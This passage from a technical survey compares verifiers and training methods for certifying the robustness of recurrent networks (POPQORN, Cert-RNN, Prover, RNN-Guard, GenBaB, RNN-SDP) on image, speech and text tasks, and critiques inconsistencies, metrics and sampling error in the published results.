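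Using the overlap instead of the zonotope alone raises certified accuracy on film reviews from 6.80% to 14.81% for an LSTM with 32 units, but only from 17.38% to 17.83% for a GRU of the same width. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTM having more nonlinear functions. They don't report the perturbation size for this comparison. In the corresponding test on Yelp reviews, the clean accuracies are the same as those of networks trained with RNN-Guard, so the comparison probably uses networks whose training already favoured these bounds.

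The RNN-Guard paper also compares six ways of training. Two of them, FGSM and PGD, are forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples. FGSM makes each attack in a single gradient step, and PGD uses several small ones. The three certified methods are Cert-RNN, RNN-Guard and an adaptation of POPQORN. The table shows results on film reviews at a radius of 0.03 with every word perturbed, for networks with 32 units. Each cell gives the percentage for the plain network, then for the LSTM. The adaptive attack tries many combinations of attack algorithms and settings.

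| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.0 / 75.2 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 26.5 / 44.7 | 6.3 / 30.3 |
| FGSM | 73.9 / 75.9 | 3.3 / 1.0 | 50.9 / 62.2 | 20.5 / 54.3 |
| PGD | 73.4 / 76.0 | 49.8 / 0.7 | 67.0 / 62.1 | 29.5 / 46.9 |
| POPQORN, adapted | 76.0 / 74.8 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 4.5 / 38.9 | 2.2 / 30.1 |
| Cert-RNN | 76.3 / 74.6 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 1.7 / 36.2 | 0.6 / 23.2 |
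| RNN-Guard | 67.6 / 73.9 | 65.3 / 65.3 | 65.7 / 67.6 | 61.4 / 56.8 |

Some of these figures contradict each other, because certified accuracy should never exceed accuracy under attack. The LSTM trained with RNN-Guard has a certified accuracy of 65.3% but an accuracy of 56.8% under the adaptive attack. The gap is larger for the plain network trained with PGD, which has a certified accuracy of 49.8% and an accuracy of 29.5% under attack. On toxic comments, a plain network trained with RNN-Guard has a certified accuracy of 76.4% and an accuracy of 36.6% under attack.

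With a sound verifier, accuracy under attack cannot fall below certified accuracy if both tests use the same network, inputs and radius. Zhang and colleagues state the same radius for both tests on film reviews, but the reported accuracy under attack is below the certified accuracy. The attack may have exceeded its limit, the tests may have used different networks or inputs, or the verifier may contain an error. Until someone resolves the conflict, readers cannot rely on the certified figures as guarantees. The PGD results don't show which explanation is right, because they are all above the certified figures.

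Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of Cert-RNN and POPQORN training to the fact that both prepare the network for changes to only one word. That could explain why such training helps little, but here the trained networks do worse under attack than networks with no defence. The plain network's accuracy under PGD falls from 26.5% with normal training to 1.7% with Cert-RNN training. The comparison also changes both the bounding method and the perturbation set. Training RNN-Guard twice, once with changes to one word and once with changes to all words, would have isolated the effect of the perturbation set.

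### More robust, or only easier to bound?

Du and colleagues used Cert-RNN to compare training methods by their one-frame radii, with 500 inputs per dataset. On toxic comments, they report a radius of 0.0205 for a plain network trained normally, 0.0258 after adversarial training with FGSM and 0.0238 after adversarial training with PGD. Interval training, which lowers an interval bound on the worst-case loss, gave 0.0416. They conclude that adversarial training improves provable robustness only slightly, while interval training improves it a great deal.

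The conclusion depends on the radius for the undefended network, which Du and colleagues give as 0.0205 in the text but 0.0332 in their tables. Against 0.0332, both kinds of adversarial training reduce the radius, and interval training raises it by a quarter instead of doubling it. The gap between the two figures is too large to be sampling error with 500 inputs. The figures in the text might be medians, since the accompanying plots mark the median and a few large radii could pull the mean well above it, but Du and colleagues do not say so.

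They then trained networks with Cert-RNN's own bounds, which are tighter than intervals. These are the mean radii:

| Task | Normal training | Interval training | Training with Cert-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.0207 | 0.0219 | 0.0224 |
| Toxic comments | 0.0332 | 0.0428 | 0.0436 |
| Web addresses | 0.0361 | 0.0702 | 0.0730 |

The gain from interval training ranges from 6% on film reviews to 94% on web addresses, and Cert-RNN's tighter bounds add another 2% to 4%. Interval training lowers accuracy from 94% to 92% on web addresses and raises it from 76% to 80% on film reviews.

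A larger certified radius may only mean that the network's outputs have become easier to bound. Du and colleagues report no attacks on the defended networks, so we cannot tell from the radii whether those networks became harder to fool. If training also adjusted the character vectors for web addresses, some of the large gain on that task could come from a change in the vectors' scale.

Zhang and colleagues attacked their networks, and the results suggest that training with RNN-Guard makes an LSTM both harder to fool and easier to verify. Under the adaptive attack, the LSTM trained with RNN-Guard keeps 56.8% accuracy, against 30.3% for the normally trained one. The LSTM trained with FGSM keeps 54.3%, but its certified accuracy is 1.0%, 64 points below that of the RNN-Guard LSTM. Most of that gap appears to come from how easily the verifier can bound the two networks, as exhaustive testing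 showed for the networks trained with ARC.

The benefit under attack is much larger for the plain network. Its accuracy under the adaptive attack is 61.4% after RNN-Guard training and 29.5% after PGD training, the best of the other methods. On Yelp reviews, the LSTM trained with PGD is slightly more accurate under PGD attack than the one trained with RNN-Guard (71.4% versus 68.5%), but its certified accuracy is less than half as high (29.6% versus 66.4%). Zhang and colleagues report no adaptive-attack results for Yelp because the computation ran out of time. RNN-Guard training is also slow. One pass through the film reviews takes 58 minutes for the 32-unit LSTM, compared with 9 seconds for normal training.

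## Comparisons of verifiers on the same task

If two verifiers run on the same weights, inputs and perturbation set, any difference in the results comes from the verifiers or from how the researchers ran them. The Prover and Cert-RNN papers each compare their own verifier with POPQORN on LSTMs that read digits, and each finds that its own verifier certifies larger radii in less time. But the running times the two papers give for POPQORN are so far apart that they probably measure different things, which makes it hard to compare Prover with Cert-RNN.

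### Prover and POPQORN on ten images

Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on only ten images because POPQORN is slow. They perturbed one frame at a time on an LSTM with seven frames and 32 units, and found each radius with the binary search that Ko and colleagues had used.

Both versions of Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN across the frames, and learned planes did better than fixed ones. Ryou and colleagues measured running times on the first frame, where a change has to pass through all seven updates. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image. Prover took 348 seconds with learned planes (6.2 times as fast) and 65 seconds with fixed planes (33 times as fast).

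These ratios may not hold for other networks. With learned planes, Prover repeats its optimization for every rival class, while POPQORN can use the same planes for every class. If each rival class takes equally long, going from ten digits to 35 spoken commands multiplies Prover's optimization time by about 3.8 (34/9), which reduces a sixfold speed advantage to less than twofold. Ryou and colleagues state that POPQORN does not scale to their speech classifiers, but they don't report its running times on them.

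Ryou and colleagues' largest test compares the two versions of Prover on a network with four LSTM layers of 256 units each, which recognises six activities from motion-sensor recordings with 88% accuracy. The version with learned planes certified more recordings than the version with fixed planes at every perturbation size. Although this network is far larger than the speech classifiers, Prover needed less time for it, which Ryou and colleagues attribute to the small number of classes.

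### Cert-RNN and POPQORN on 17 digit networks

Du and colleagues ran POPQORN and Cert-RNN on eight plain networks and nine LSTMs, perturbing one frame at a time and keeping the smallest radius for each image. They also ran the coarse version of Cert-RNN, which bounds the sigmoid and the tanh separately before multiplying them. These are the mean radii and running times for the LSTMs:

| Frames, units | Radius: POPQORN | Radius: coarse Cert-RNN | Radius: Cert-RNN | Minutes: POPQORN | Minutes: Cert-RNN |
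|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 32 | 0.0152 | 0.0132 | 0.0187 | 46.78 | 2.66 |
| 1, 64 | 0.0152 | 0.0134 | 0.0178 | 53.09 | 4.92 |
| 1, 128 | 0.0143 | 0.0113 | 0.0184 | 53.09 | 3.98 |
| 2, 32 | 0.0147 | 0.0132 | 0.0176 | 150.00 | 8.42 |
| 2, 64 | 0.0145 | 0.0127 | 0.0167 | 246.50 | 11.92 |
| 2, 128 | 0.0129 | 0.0114 | 0.0143 | 192.77 | 12.77 |
| 4, 32 | 0.0093 | 0.0071 | 0.0095 | 551.70 | 29.24 |
| 4, 64 | 0.0088 | 0.0061 | 0.0092 | 593.31 | 37.13 |
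| 7, 32 | 0.0054 | 0.0031 | 0.0056 | 1,522.77 | 90.99 |

Cert-RNN's radii are 17% to 29% larger than POPQORN's with one frame, but only 2% to 5% larger with four or seven. At seven frames the difference is 0.0002. Part of that may come from the search, which as printed adds 0.00012 to the largest radius that Cert-RNN certified. If POPQORN's radii do not include the same excess, it explains more than half of the difference. Du and colleagues report significance tests for the eight plain networks, all with p-values below one in a million, but none for the LSTMs, where the differences are smaller.

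The narrowing gap is evidence against their claim that POPQORN is less precise because it loses the correlation between variables. Such a loss should accumulate from step to step, so POPQORN should fall further behind on longer sequences. The coarse version of Cert-RNN does fall further behind, with a mean radius 13% below POPQORN's for the 32-unit LSTM with one frame and 43% below with seven.

Cert-RNN's advantage over POPQORN is larger on plain networks and has no clear trend. Its radii for digits are 32% to 87% larger than POPQORN's. For text, Cert-RNN's mean radius is 2.3 times POPQORN's on film reviews (where POPQORN's is 0.0091), 1.7 times on toxic comments (0.0190) and 1.3 times on web addresses (0.0282). There is no comparison for LSTMs on text because POPQORN needed more than 24 hours for a single word.

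There is also no comparison of POPQORN and Cert-RNN with all frames perturbed. Du and colleagues write that POPQORN cannot handle this case, but Ko and colleagues derived POPQORN's bounds for it and used it in their main experiment on digits. Running POPQORN on the plain networks that Cert-RNN certified with all frames perturbed would have provided this comparison.

Cert-RNN is 11 to 21 times as fast as POPQORN on the LSTMs. (Du and colleagues write that it is 23 times as fast on the LSTM with one frame and 32 units, but their own figures give 17.6.) Between one frame and seven, POPQORN's time grows 33-fold and Cert-RNN's 34-fold, so the two slow down at nearly the same rate, although Du and colleagues argue that POPQORN slows down greatly on larger LSTMs while Cert-RNN remains efficient.

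On plain networks for digits, POPQORN is four to nine times as fast as Cert-RNN in all eight cases. Du and colleagues explain that POPQORN's code runs calculations in parallel, while Cert-RNN's does not. On plain networks for text, however, Cert-RNN is 12 to 33 times as fast as POPQORN.

### Why POPQORN's running times disagree

Ryou et al. and Du et al. both timed POPQORN on an LSTM with seven frames and 32 units. Ryou et al. report 2,160 seconds, while Du et al. report 1,522.77 minutes (91,366 seconds), which is 42 times as long. Du et al. searched all seven frames and Ryou et al. timed only the first, which accounts for a factor of about seven and leaves a factor of six. Du et al. also used a slower card, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti rather than a Tesla V100. Du et al. tried 12 radii per frame, and Ryou et al. may have tried a different number.

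This arithmetic treats 1,522.77 minutes as the time for one image. That cannot be right if the test covered 1,000 images on a single card, as described, because the test would have taken almost three years, and Du and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. The figure makes more sense as the total for 1,000 images. It would then also be close to the times Ko and colleagues published for 1,000 inputs, which were about four hours for LSTMs with four frames and a day for LSTMs with 14.

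If 1,522.77 minutes is the total time, POPQORN took 91 seconds per image, or 13 seconds per frame. It would then be about 165 times as fast as in the Prover test, despite running on a slower card, so the two results would still disagree, but in the opposite direction.

Batching could explain this. POPQORN runs on a graphics card, which can fit many planes at once, so extra work may add little time. In the one-frame LSTMs, going from 32 to 64 units doubles the number of planes but raises POPQORN's time by only 13%. If the same holds for images, a batch of ten takes nearly as long as a batch of 1,000. The ten images in the Prover test took six hours in total for the first frame. The 1,000 images in the Cert-RNN test took 25 hours for seven frames, or 3.6 hours per frame. These totals are close, considering the differences in hardware and search.

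The times on text fit this explanation. For plain networks, POPQORN's time rises 930-fold, from 1.44 minutes on digits with 14 frames to 1,342 minutes on film reviews averaging 22 words, while Cert-RNN's time only triples. Digits cut into the same number of frames are easy to process together, but reviews have different lengths, so POPQORN may have had to process them one at a time. Running POPQORN on one network with batches of one, ten and 1,000 images would test this directly.

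The trained weights are unlikely to explain much of the difference in time, because POPQORN fits the same number of planes for any two networks of the same size. But the weights strongly affect the radius, in this LSTM as in the plain networks. POPQORN's mean radius here is 0.0054, a third of the 0.0165 that Ko and colleagues published for a network of the same description, while POPQORN and Cert-RNN differ by only 4% on the same weights.

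### Prover against Cert-RNN

Neither group tested the other's verifier, so the two studies can be compared only indirectly, through each verifier's speed relative to POPQORN. Prover is 33 times as fast as POPQORN with fixed planes and 6 times as fast with learned planes. Cert-RNN is 17 times as fast as POPQORN on the seven-frame LSTM, which would put it between the two versions of Prover.

That ranking does not hold if the batch sizes differed. POPQORN takes longer per image in a batch of ten than in a batch of 1,000, so its competitor's speed advantage would look larger in the first test than in the second. If 90.99 minutes is the total for 1,000 images, the times give a different order, with Cert-RNN needing about 0.8 seconds per image to search one frame, against 65 and 348 seconds for Prover. An advantage this large is plausible because Cert-RNN computes its planes from formulas, while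 Prover solves a linear program for each one.

Indirect evidence favours Prover over Cert-RNN on precision. Ryou and colleagues report that Prover significantly outperforms POPQORN on a seven-frame LSTM, while Cert-RNN barely improves on POPQORN for a network of that size. But Prover's result comes from ten images, and the advantage over POPQORN can change with the weights. In Cert-RNN's tests on plain networks with four frames, its advantage is 32% with 32 units and 65% with 64. Most likely, Cert-RNN is faster and Prover is tighter on LSTMs with several frames, but confirming this would take a test on shared weights, like the one between DeepPrism and Prover on spoken digits.

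### Branch-and-bound for functions other than ReLU

The verifiers above were built for recurrent networks, but a general-purpose verifier can in principle also handle an LSTM by unrolling it into one large calculation made of weighted sums, sigmoids, tanhs and products. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework of this kind, GenBaB. Branch-and-bound splits a problem that the bounds cannot settle into smaller ones and bounds each of those, as Lin and Hong's verifier does when it splits a neuron. Shi and colleagues note that earlier work on branch-and-bound concentrated on ReLU and similar functions made of straight pieces.

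Splitting is less effective on the products in an LSTM than on a ReLU, where one split at zero removes the relaxation error. In the earlier example, a sigmoid value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a tanh value lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the coarse planes for their product are 0.1 apart. Splitting the tanh range at zero still leaves the planes in each half 0.05 apart. Each further halving of either range halves the gap again but doubles the number of cases, so the choice of what to split matters a lot.

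GenBaB chooses a split by estimating how much each candidate would improve the final bound. It saves time by reusing linear bounds it has already computed instead of bounding the whole network again for each candidate. Such an estimate should give a low rank to an influential neuron with almost no relaxation error, but the SHAP ranking that Lin and Hong use can select that neuron.

For smooth functions such as tanh, GenBaB optimizes the split points in advance and stores them in a table, then looks them up during verification.

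GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2023 and 2024. This makes it a strong candidate for a comparison on LSTMs, but an overall win does not show how well a verifier performs on one type of network. Shi and colleagues also apply GenBaB outside ordinary neural networks, to a problem in planning electrical power grids.

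Lin and Hong compare their verifier with POPQORN's bounds, which use no splitting. Splitting can only improve on POPQORN, because the program starts from POPQORN's result and continues if that does not certify the input. The comparison measures how much splitting adds, but not whether it is the best use of the extra time. With the full 31 splits, the program recomputes bounds for 62 branches. Prover could use the same time to adjust its planes, and a comparison with equal time limits would show which approach certifies more inputs.

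### A bound on how fast the output can change

Another kind of certificate limits how steeply a network's output can change anywhere. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|f(v_2) - f(v_1)\|_2 \le L\,\|v_2 - v_1\|_2 \quad \text{for all } v_1, v_2.$$

For a classifier, such a constant gives a certified radius without a search. If the scores have Lipschitz constant $L$, a perturbation can change the margin between two of them by at most $\sqrt{2}L$ times its L2 size. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 5, the predicted class stays the same for any perturbation with L2 size below 2/(1.414 × 5), or about 0.28. This radius applies to the whole sequence, whereas POPQORN's applies to each frame.

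Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute an upper bound on $L$ for plain networks. Their method, RNN-SDP, unrolls the network and uses the fact that the slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1. If the number entering a neuron changes by $\Delta v$ and its output by $\Delta h$, then $\Delta h$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v$, and therefore

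$$\Delta h\,(\Delta v - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

RNN-SDP gives each neuron's inequality a positive weight and looks for the smallest $L$ that these inequalities together imply. This optimization problem is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve to its global optimum.

A network with a single neuron and output $w\tanh(x)$ shows the calculation. The goal is to prove $w^2\Delta h^2 \le L^2\Delta x^2$. With weight $2t$ on the inequality, it is enough that

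$$w^2\Delta h^2 - L^2\Delta x^2 + 2t\,\Delta h\,(\Delta x - \Delta h) \le 0$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, because the last term is never negative for changes that can really occur. This condition holds if $t$ is greater than $w^2/2$ and $L^2$ is at least $t^2/(2t - w^2)$. The smallest value is $w^2$, at $t = w^2$, so the method proves $L = |w|$, which is exactly the steepest slope of the function.

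Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested RNN-SDP on 100 tanh networks that predict the water levels in three simulated, connected tanks from the inflows. They compared its upper bound on $L$ with a lower bound, which they found by using gradient ascent to search for pairs of inputs between which the output changes as steeply as possible. They did not compare RNN-SDP with other verifiers. The upper bound was less than 1% above the lower bound for one-step sequences and about 30% above it for long sequences of up to 100 steps. The true constant lies between the two bounds, so RNN-SDP overestimates it by at most about 30%. With that overestimate, a classifier's certified radius would be at most about 23% smaller than with the true constant.

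A second search, using ten million random pairs, found much gentler changes than gradient ascent did, and the gap grew with sequence length. Hamelbeck and Schiffer warn that random sampling can make a network look less sensitive than it is.

The 30% figure is impressive for 100 steps, but these networks are unusually easy to bound. They were trained until the recurrent weights could only shrink differences between hidden states, so both real perturbations and relaxation errors fade from step to step. The weights of an ordinary classifier are not restricted in this way. The proof also relies on functions of one number with a limited slope, and the products in an LSTM do not have that form.

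A Lipschitz constant covers every possible input, so it can be a poor guide to any particular one. If a classifier's scores change steeply around a few unusual inputs, the constant rises and the radius shrinks for every input. Restricting the inputs to between −1 and 1 lowered Hamelbeck and Schiffer's bound by only 1.1% on average. Their constant also allows for errors in the starting hidden state, which matter for controllers that restart often. A film-review classifier always starts from the same state, so this allowance would shrink its radius without any benefit.

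## Comparisons across image, speech and text tasks

A comparison of verifiers works best with the same network and inputs, but different tasks need different networks. Finding out whether speech is harder to certify than film reviews therefore means comparing studies that also differ in many other ways. The table lists the main differences. "Correct only" means that the researchers tested only inputs that the network classified correctly before any perturbation.

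| Study | Task | Classes | Steps | Clean accuracy | What changes, and its unit | Frames that change | Inputs tested | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 10 | 4–14 | – | Pixels, from 0 to 1 | All | 1,000 in timing tests | Mean radius |
| Du and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 10 | 1–14 | 89–99% | Pixels, from 0 to 1 | One | 1,000, correct only | Mean radius |
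| Ryou and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 10 | 4 or 7 | 96–97% | Pixels, from 0 to 1 | All | 100, correct only | Certified rate |
| Lin and Hong | Photographs, pen strokes | 10 | 8–45 | – | Input numbers, L2 distance per step | All | 50, errors included | Inputs recovered by splitting |
| Ryou and colleagues | Spoken digits | 10 | 15 on average | 83.6% | Waveform, decibels relative to peak | All | 100, correct only | Certified rate |
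| Ryou and colleagues | Spoken commands | 35 | – | 80% | Waveform, decibels relative to peak | All | 100, correct only | Certified rate |
| Ryou and colleagues | Physical activities | 6 | Half-second windows, up to 6 seconds | 88% | Motion-sensor readings | All | 100, correct only | Certified rate |
| Du and colleagues | Reviews, comments, web addresses | 2 | 22–48 on average | 76–98% | Word or character vectors, per coordinate | One | 1,000, correct only | Mean radius |
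| La Malfa and colleagues | Reviews, news | 2–7 | At most 14–100 | – | Word vectors, share of largest distance | One | 100 texts per dataset | Mean radius |
| Jia and colleagues | Long film reviews | 2 | Over 200 on average | 81% (convolutional) | Words, from a synonym list | All | 1,000, errors included | Certified accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues (ARC) | Short film reviews | 2 | 17 on average | 80–85% | Words, from listed edits | Up to two per rule | Whole test set, errors included | Certified accuracy |

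The word "layer" can also be misleading because the papers use it in two senses. Ko and colleagues and Du and colleagues call each time step a layer, so when Du and colleagues conclude that LSTMs with fewer layers are more robust, they mean LSTMs that read fewer frames. Ryou and colleagues use the word for stacked LSTMs, each reading the output of the one below.

### The same digits, with different results

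Studies can disagree even when they share a task, a unit of measurement and an architecture. Ryou and colleagues and Du and colleagues each trained a 32-unit LSTM that reads a digit in seven frames, with almost equal accuracy (96.5% and 96.6%). Prover certified 63% of images for the first network when every pixel could change by up to 0.01. Cert-RNN's certified radii for the second network averaged only 0.0056, with a standard deviation of 0.0015, even though just one frame could change.

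Those two numbers limit how many images Cert-RNN could have certified at 0.01. If radii have a standard deviation $s$, the share that lie at least $a$ above the mean can be no more than

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + a^2} = \frac{0.0015^2}{0.0015^2 + 0.0044^2} \approx 10\%,$$

whatever the shape of their distribution. The study with the stronger attacker thus reports a certified rate at least six times as high.

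Prover's tighter planes may explain part of the gap, but the trained weights probably matter a great deal, since POPQORN's mean radius also differed threefold between two networks that fit this description. If results can vary this much on one dataset, a similar gap between digits and speech may have nothing to do with the task.

### Units without a common scale

Measuring pixel changes in decibels means little. The brightest pixel in a digit has a value of about 1, so a change of 0.01 is about −40 dB relative to the peak. With fixed planes, Prover certified 89% of images at that level for its LSTM with four frames and one layer of 32 units. On spoken digits, it reached a similar rate, 86%, only at −90 dB, a perturbation about 316 times smaller relative to the peak.

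The 316-fold difference does not mean that the image classifier is 316 times as robust as the speech classifier, because their inputs and preprocessing differ. The speech classifier reads about 3,000 samples in 15 frames, compared with 784 pixels in four frames for the image classifier, and the attacker can change all of them. The logarithm in the speech classifier's preprocessing also magnifies changes in quiet frequency bands. Equal decibel levels would not be equally noticeable either, because people perceive a change relative to the peak differently in images and sound.

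For text, La Malfa and colleagues tried to remove the arbitrary scale of word vectors by rescaling the coordinates to lie between 0 and 1 and dividing each radius by the largest possible distance. The mean radius for convolutional networks still fell by a factor of about 140 as the vectors grew from five coordinates to 100.

Part of that fall comes from the scaling. The longest L2 distance across a cube with sides of length 1 is the square root of its number of dimensions, or 2.2 for five dimensions and 10 for 100. Dividing by this distance makes the same radius look 4.5 times smaller in the larger space. The rest of the fall is a factor of about 30, which La Malfa and colleagues suggest may reflect a general link between the number of input dimensions and vulnerability to attack. They also acknowledge that distance alone is a poor guide to how much a replacement matters in high-dimensional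 vectors such as GloVe's.

A certificate for two synonym substitutions is defined by how many words may change and which replacements are allowed. Synonym lists define no distance between words, so this limit cannot be converted into a change in pixel values.

### One rival class or 34

The number of rival classes also differs between tasks, and a verifier must prove a margin against each one. If it could prove each margin for 98% of inputs, and successes were independent across margins, it would certify 98% of reviews (one margin), 83% of digits (nine) and 50% of commands (34).

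Failures on different margins are not independent in practice, because all the margins depend on the same hidden state, and loose bounds on that state can make many of them fail at once. If each of 34 margins succeeds on 98% of inputs, the certified rate could be anywhere from 32%, if no input fails on more than one margin, to 98%, if the same inputs fail on all of them. Correcting a published rate for the number of classes therefore requires knowing which margins failed on which inputs.

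This effect may also appear in text. With 50-coordinate GloVe vectors, La Malfa and colleagues report mean lower bounds of 0.018 and 0.007 for their two datasets with two classes, 0.005 for the one with four and 0.001 for the one with seven. They conclude that networks trained on longer texts are more robust, but AG News has a slightly smaller bound than the short film reviews, even though its texts are about twice as long. The number of classes fits the order of the bounds better, though four datasets that differ in subject and vocabulary are too few to show that it causes the differences.

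### A larger network that takes less time

The number of classes also affects running time. Prover runs up to 100 rounds of optimization for each rival class, so it may need 3,400 rounds for a spoken command, 900 for a digit and 500 for an input from a task with six classes.

Ryou and colleagues tested their largest network on HAPT, a dataset of smartphone motion-sensor recordings with six classes. Each recording contains acceleration and rotation speed in three directions, measured 50 times a second. The network has four layers of 256 units and computes 3,072 gate products at each step, compared with 300 for the command classifier and 192 for the spoken-digit classifier. Yet Prover with learned planes took less time on HAPT than on either speech task.

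The smaller number of classes, which Ryou and colleagues give as the reason, can't be the whole explanation. A rough measure of the work per step is the number of gate products multiplied by the number of rivals:

| Task | Gate products per step | Rival classes | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activities | 3,072 | 5 | 15,360 |
| Spoken commands | 300 | 34 | 10,200 |
| Spoken digits | 192 | 9 | 1,728 |

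By this measure, HAPT should be the slowest of the three, taking almost nine times as long per step as spoken digits. The measure is crude, but Prover's running time on handwritten digits rose nearly in proportion to the number of gate products as the LSTM became wider or deeper.

Early stopping is a likely reason for the difference, since an input with wide margins may need only a few of its 100 rounds. The perturbations on HAPT may also have been easier to certify, but this is hard to check because the units differ. Hardware also complicates the comparison with commands, because Ryou and colleagues ran the commands test on a GeForce RTX 2080 and the other two on a Tesla V100. The HAPT test shows that Prover can handle a network of this size, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

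### Converting rates into certified accuracy

Some of the metrics can be converted. If the tested inputs are typical of those the network classifies correctly, then

$$\text{certified accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{certified rate}.$$

This step can be needed even when a measure is called "accuracy". Du and colleagues define "verified accuracy" as the share of a dataset with a radius of at least a given size, but they test only correctly classified inputs, so their figure is a certified rate. For the plain network with two frames and 32 units, Cert-RNN certifies 75% of these inputs at 0.01, which gives a certified accuracy of about 73%.

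This formula gives the certified accuracies in the first six rows of the next table and the certified rates in the last two. The two spoken-digit rows use Prover with fixed planes, and the other Prover rows use learned planes.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Certified rate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 frames, 0.01 | 96.1% | 91% | 87% |
| Handwritten digits, 7 frames, 0.01 | 96.5% | 63% | 61% |
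| Spoken digits, −90 dB | 83.6% | 86% | 72% |
| Spoken digits, −80 dB | 83.6% | 70% | 59% |
| Spoken commands, −110 dB | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Spoken commands, −100 dB | 80% | 46% | 37% |
| Long reviews, convolutional network, synonyms | 81% | 92% | 74% |
| Short reviews, LSTM trained with ARC, deletions and synonyms | 82.5% | 88% | 72.5% |

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two tasks. Spoken digits at −80 dB have a higher certified rate than handwritten digits in seven frames (70% against 63%) but a slightly lower certified accuracy (59% against 61%), because the speech classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Even when the results appear in the same column, the perturbations are not measured on a common scale.

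A mean radius converts less reliably into the share of inputs whose radius exceeds a threshold, because that share also depends on how the radii are spread. Du and colleagues publish standard deviations, which allow a rough estimate if the radii follow a bell curve. For the plain network above, the estimates at a threshold of 0.01 are 77% for Cert-RNN and 33% for POPQORN, compared with reported rates of about 75% and 25%.

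Certified accuracy has a different baseline in each task. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, and its certified accuracy equals the share of inputs in the class it predicts. On a balanced test set, this is 50% for two classes but only about 3% for 35. It can be much higher on an unbalanced set. In Du and colleagues' test data, 62% of the film reviews are favourable and 82% of the web addresses are harmless. A certified accuracy of 65% would therefore be only 3 percentage points above the baseline for the reviews, and 17 points below it for the addresses.

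### Sampling error

The studies test between ten and a few thousand inputs. For a random sample of $n$ inputs with a certified rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The formula fails when every input passes, so for that case the last column gives the lower end of an exact 95% interval for the true rate.

| Inputs | Example | Margin of error at 50% | Lowest plausible rate if all are certified |
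|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Prover against POPQORN | ±31 points | 69% |
| 50 | Lin and Hong's splitting tests | ±14 points | 93% |
| 100 | Prover on speech and activities | ±10 points | 96% |
| 1,000 | Cert-RNN, and Jia and colleagues' reviews | ±3 points | 99.6% |

The estimate of 37% certified accuracy for spoken commands at −100 dB therefore has a margin of error of about eight points, not counting any error in the 80% clean accuracy. The margin for a difference between two separate samples of 100 is about 14 points, so the small reversal between spoken and handwritten digits could easily be due to chance.

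Comparing verifiers on the same inputs is much more precise, because only the inputs on which they disagree matter. On the two-layer LSTM, Prover certified 73 of 100 images with fixed planes and 92 with learned planes. If the learned planes certified the same 73 images and 19 more, all 19 disagreements favoured them. If the two methods were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 260,000 trials. On the single-layer LSTM, the counts were 89 and 91, so there may be only two disagreements, and both would favour the same method half the time even if the methods were equally good.

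Counting measurements instead of inputs can make a sample look larger than it is. La Malfa and colleagues average about 2,500 single-word measurements in one of their tests, but these come from 100 texts. Words in the same text share a context and a margin, so their radii tend to be correlated, and the uncertainty in the average may be closer to that of 100 measurements.

None of these margins covers variation between trained networks. Lin and Hong recommend both repeated training and larger samples with confidence intervals, and the results for the two seven-frame LSTMs suggest that repeated training matters more. Testing 100,000 images would give a very precise result for one set of weights but would not show how a retrained network would perform.

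### Certified, broken or undecided

One way to make results more informative is to run an attack alongside the verifier and report three groups: inputs with a certificate, inputs the network gets wrong (before or after an attack), and inputs that neither method settles. Jia and colleagues publish the two figures needed for this split, both measured on the same 1,000 reviews and the same substitution sets. In percent, the groups are:

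| Network and training | Certified | Wrong or broken by attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, normal | 0.0 | 93.1 | 6.9 |
| LSTM, data augmentation | 0.0 | 67.0 | 33.0 |
| LSTM, certified training | 63.0 | 35.3 | 1.7 |
| Convolutional, certified training | 74.2 | 25.0 | 0.8 |

The first two rows have the same certified accuracy, but the attack leaves almost no reviews undecided for the normally trained LSTM and a third undecided for the one trained with data augmentation. Separating mistakes on unaltered inputs from successful attacks would also help, since these mistakes account for about 19 of the 25 points in the convolutional network's middle column.

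The split also exposes inconsistent results, such as those for RNN-Guard's LSTM on film reviews, whose first two groups would add up to 108.5%.

Attacks can take far longer than certificates, however. For the convolutional network with certified training, Jia and colleagues computed 1,000 certificates in five seconds, while the attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. The size of the undecided group also depends on both the attack and the verifier, so a small group doesn't prove that the verifier is good. The normally trained LSTM has few undecided reviews only because it is so easy to fool, and the verifier certified none of them. The split also doesn't make results comparable across tasks, because 2% undecided under synonym changes and 2% undecided at −80 dB describe different threats.

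### Scaling by attacks or by perception

Dividing a certified radius by the size of the smallest known attack gives a ratio with no units. For Ko and colleagues' 32-unit LSTMs under the L-infinity norm, the mean certified radius is 8% of the mean attack distance when the input has four frames and 3% when it has 14. The same ratio could be computed for a waveform or a word vector.

The ratio of certified radius to attack distance mostly measures how tight the verifier and the attack are. If one network has a certified radius of 0.02 and an attack distance of 0.20, and another has 0.002 and 0.020, both ratios are 10%, although the first network withstands changes ten times as large. A better attack would also raise the ratio without any change to the network or the certificate.

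Using one fixed attack on an undefended reference network as the unit for each task would avoid the first problem. The references would still have to be comparable across tasks, and the best-known speech attack targets a transcription system, not a classifier.

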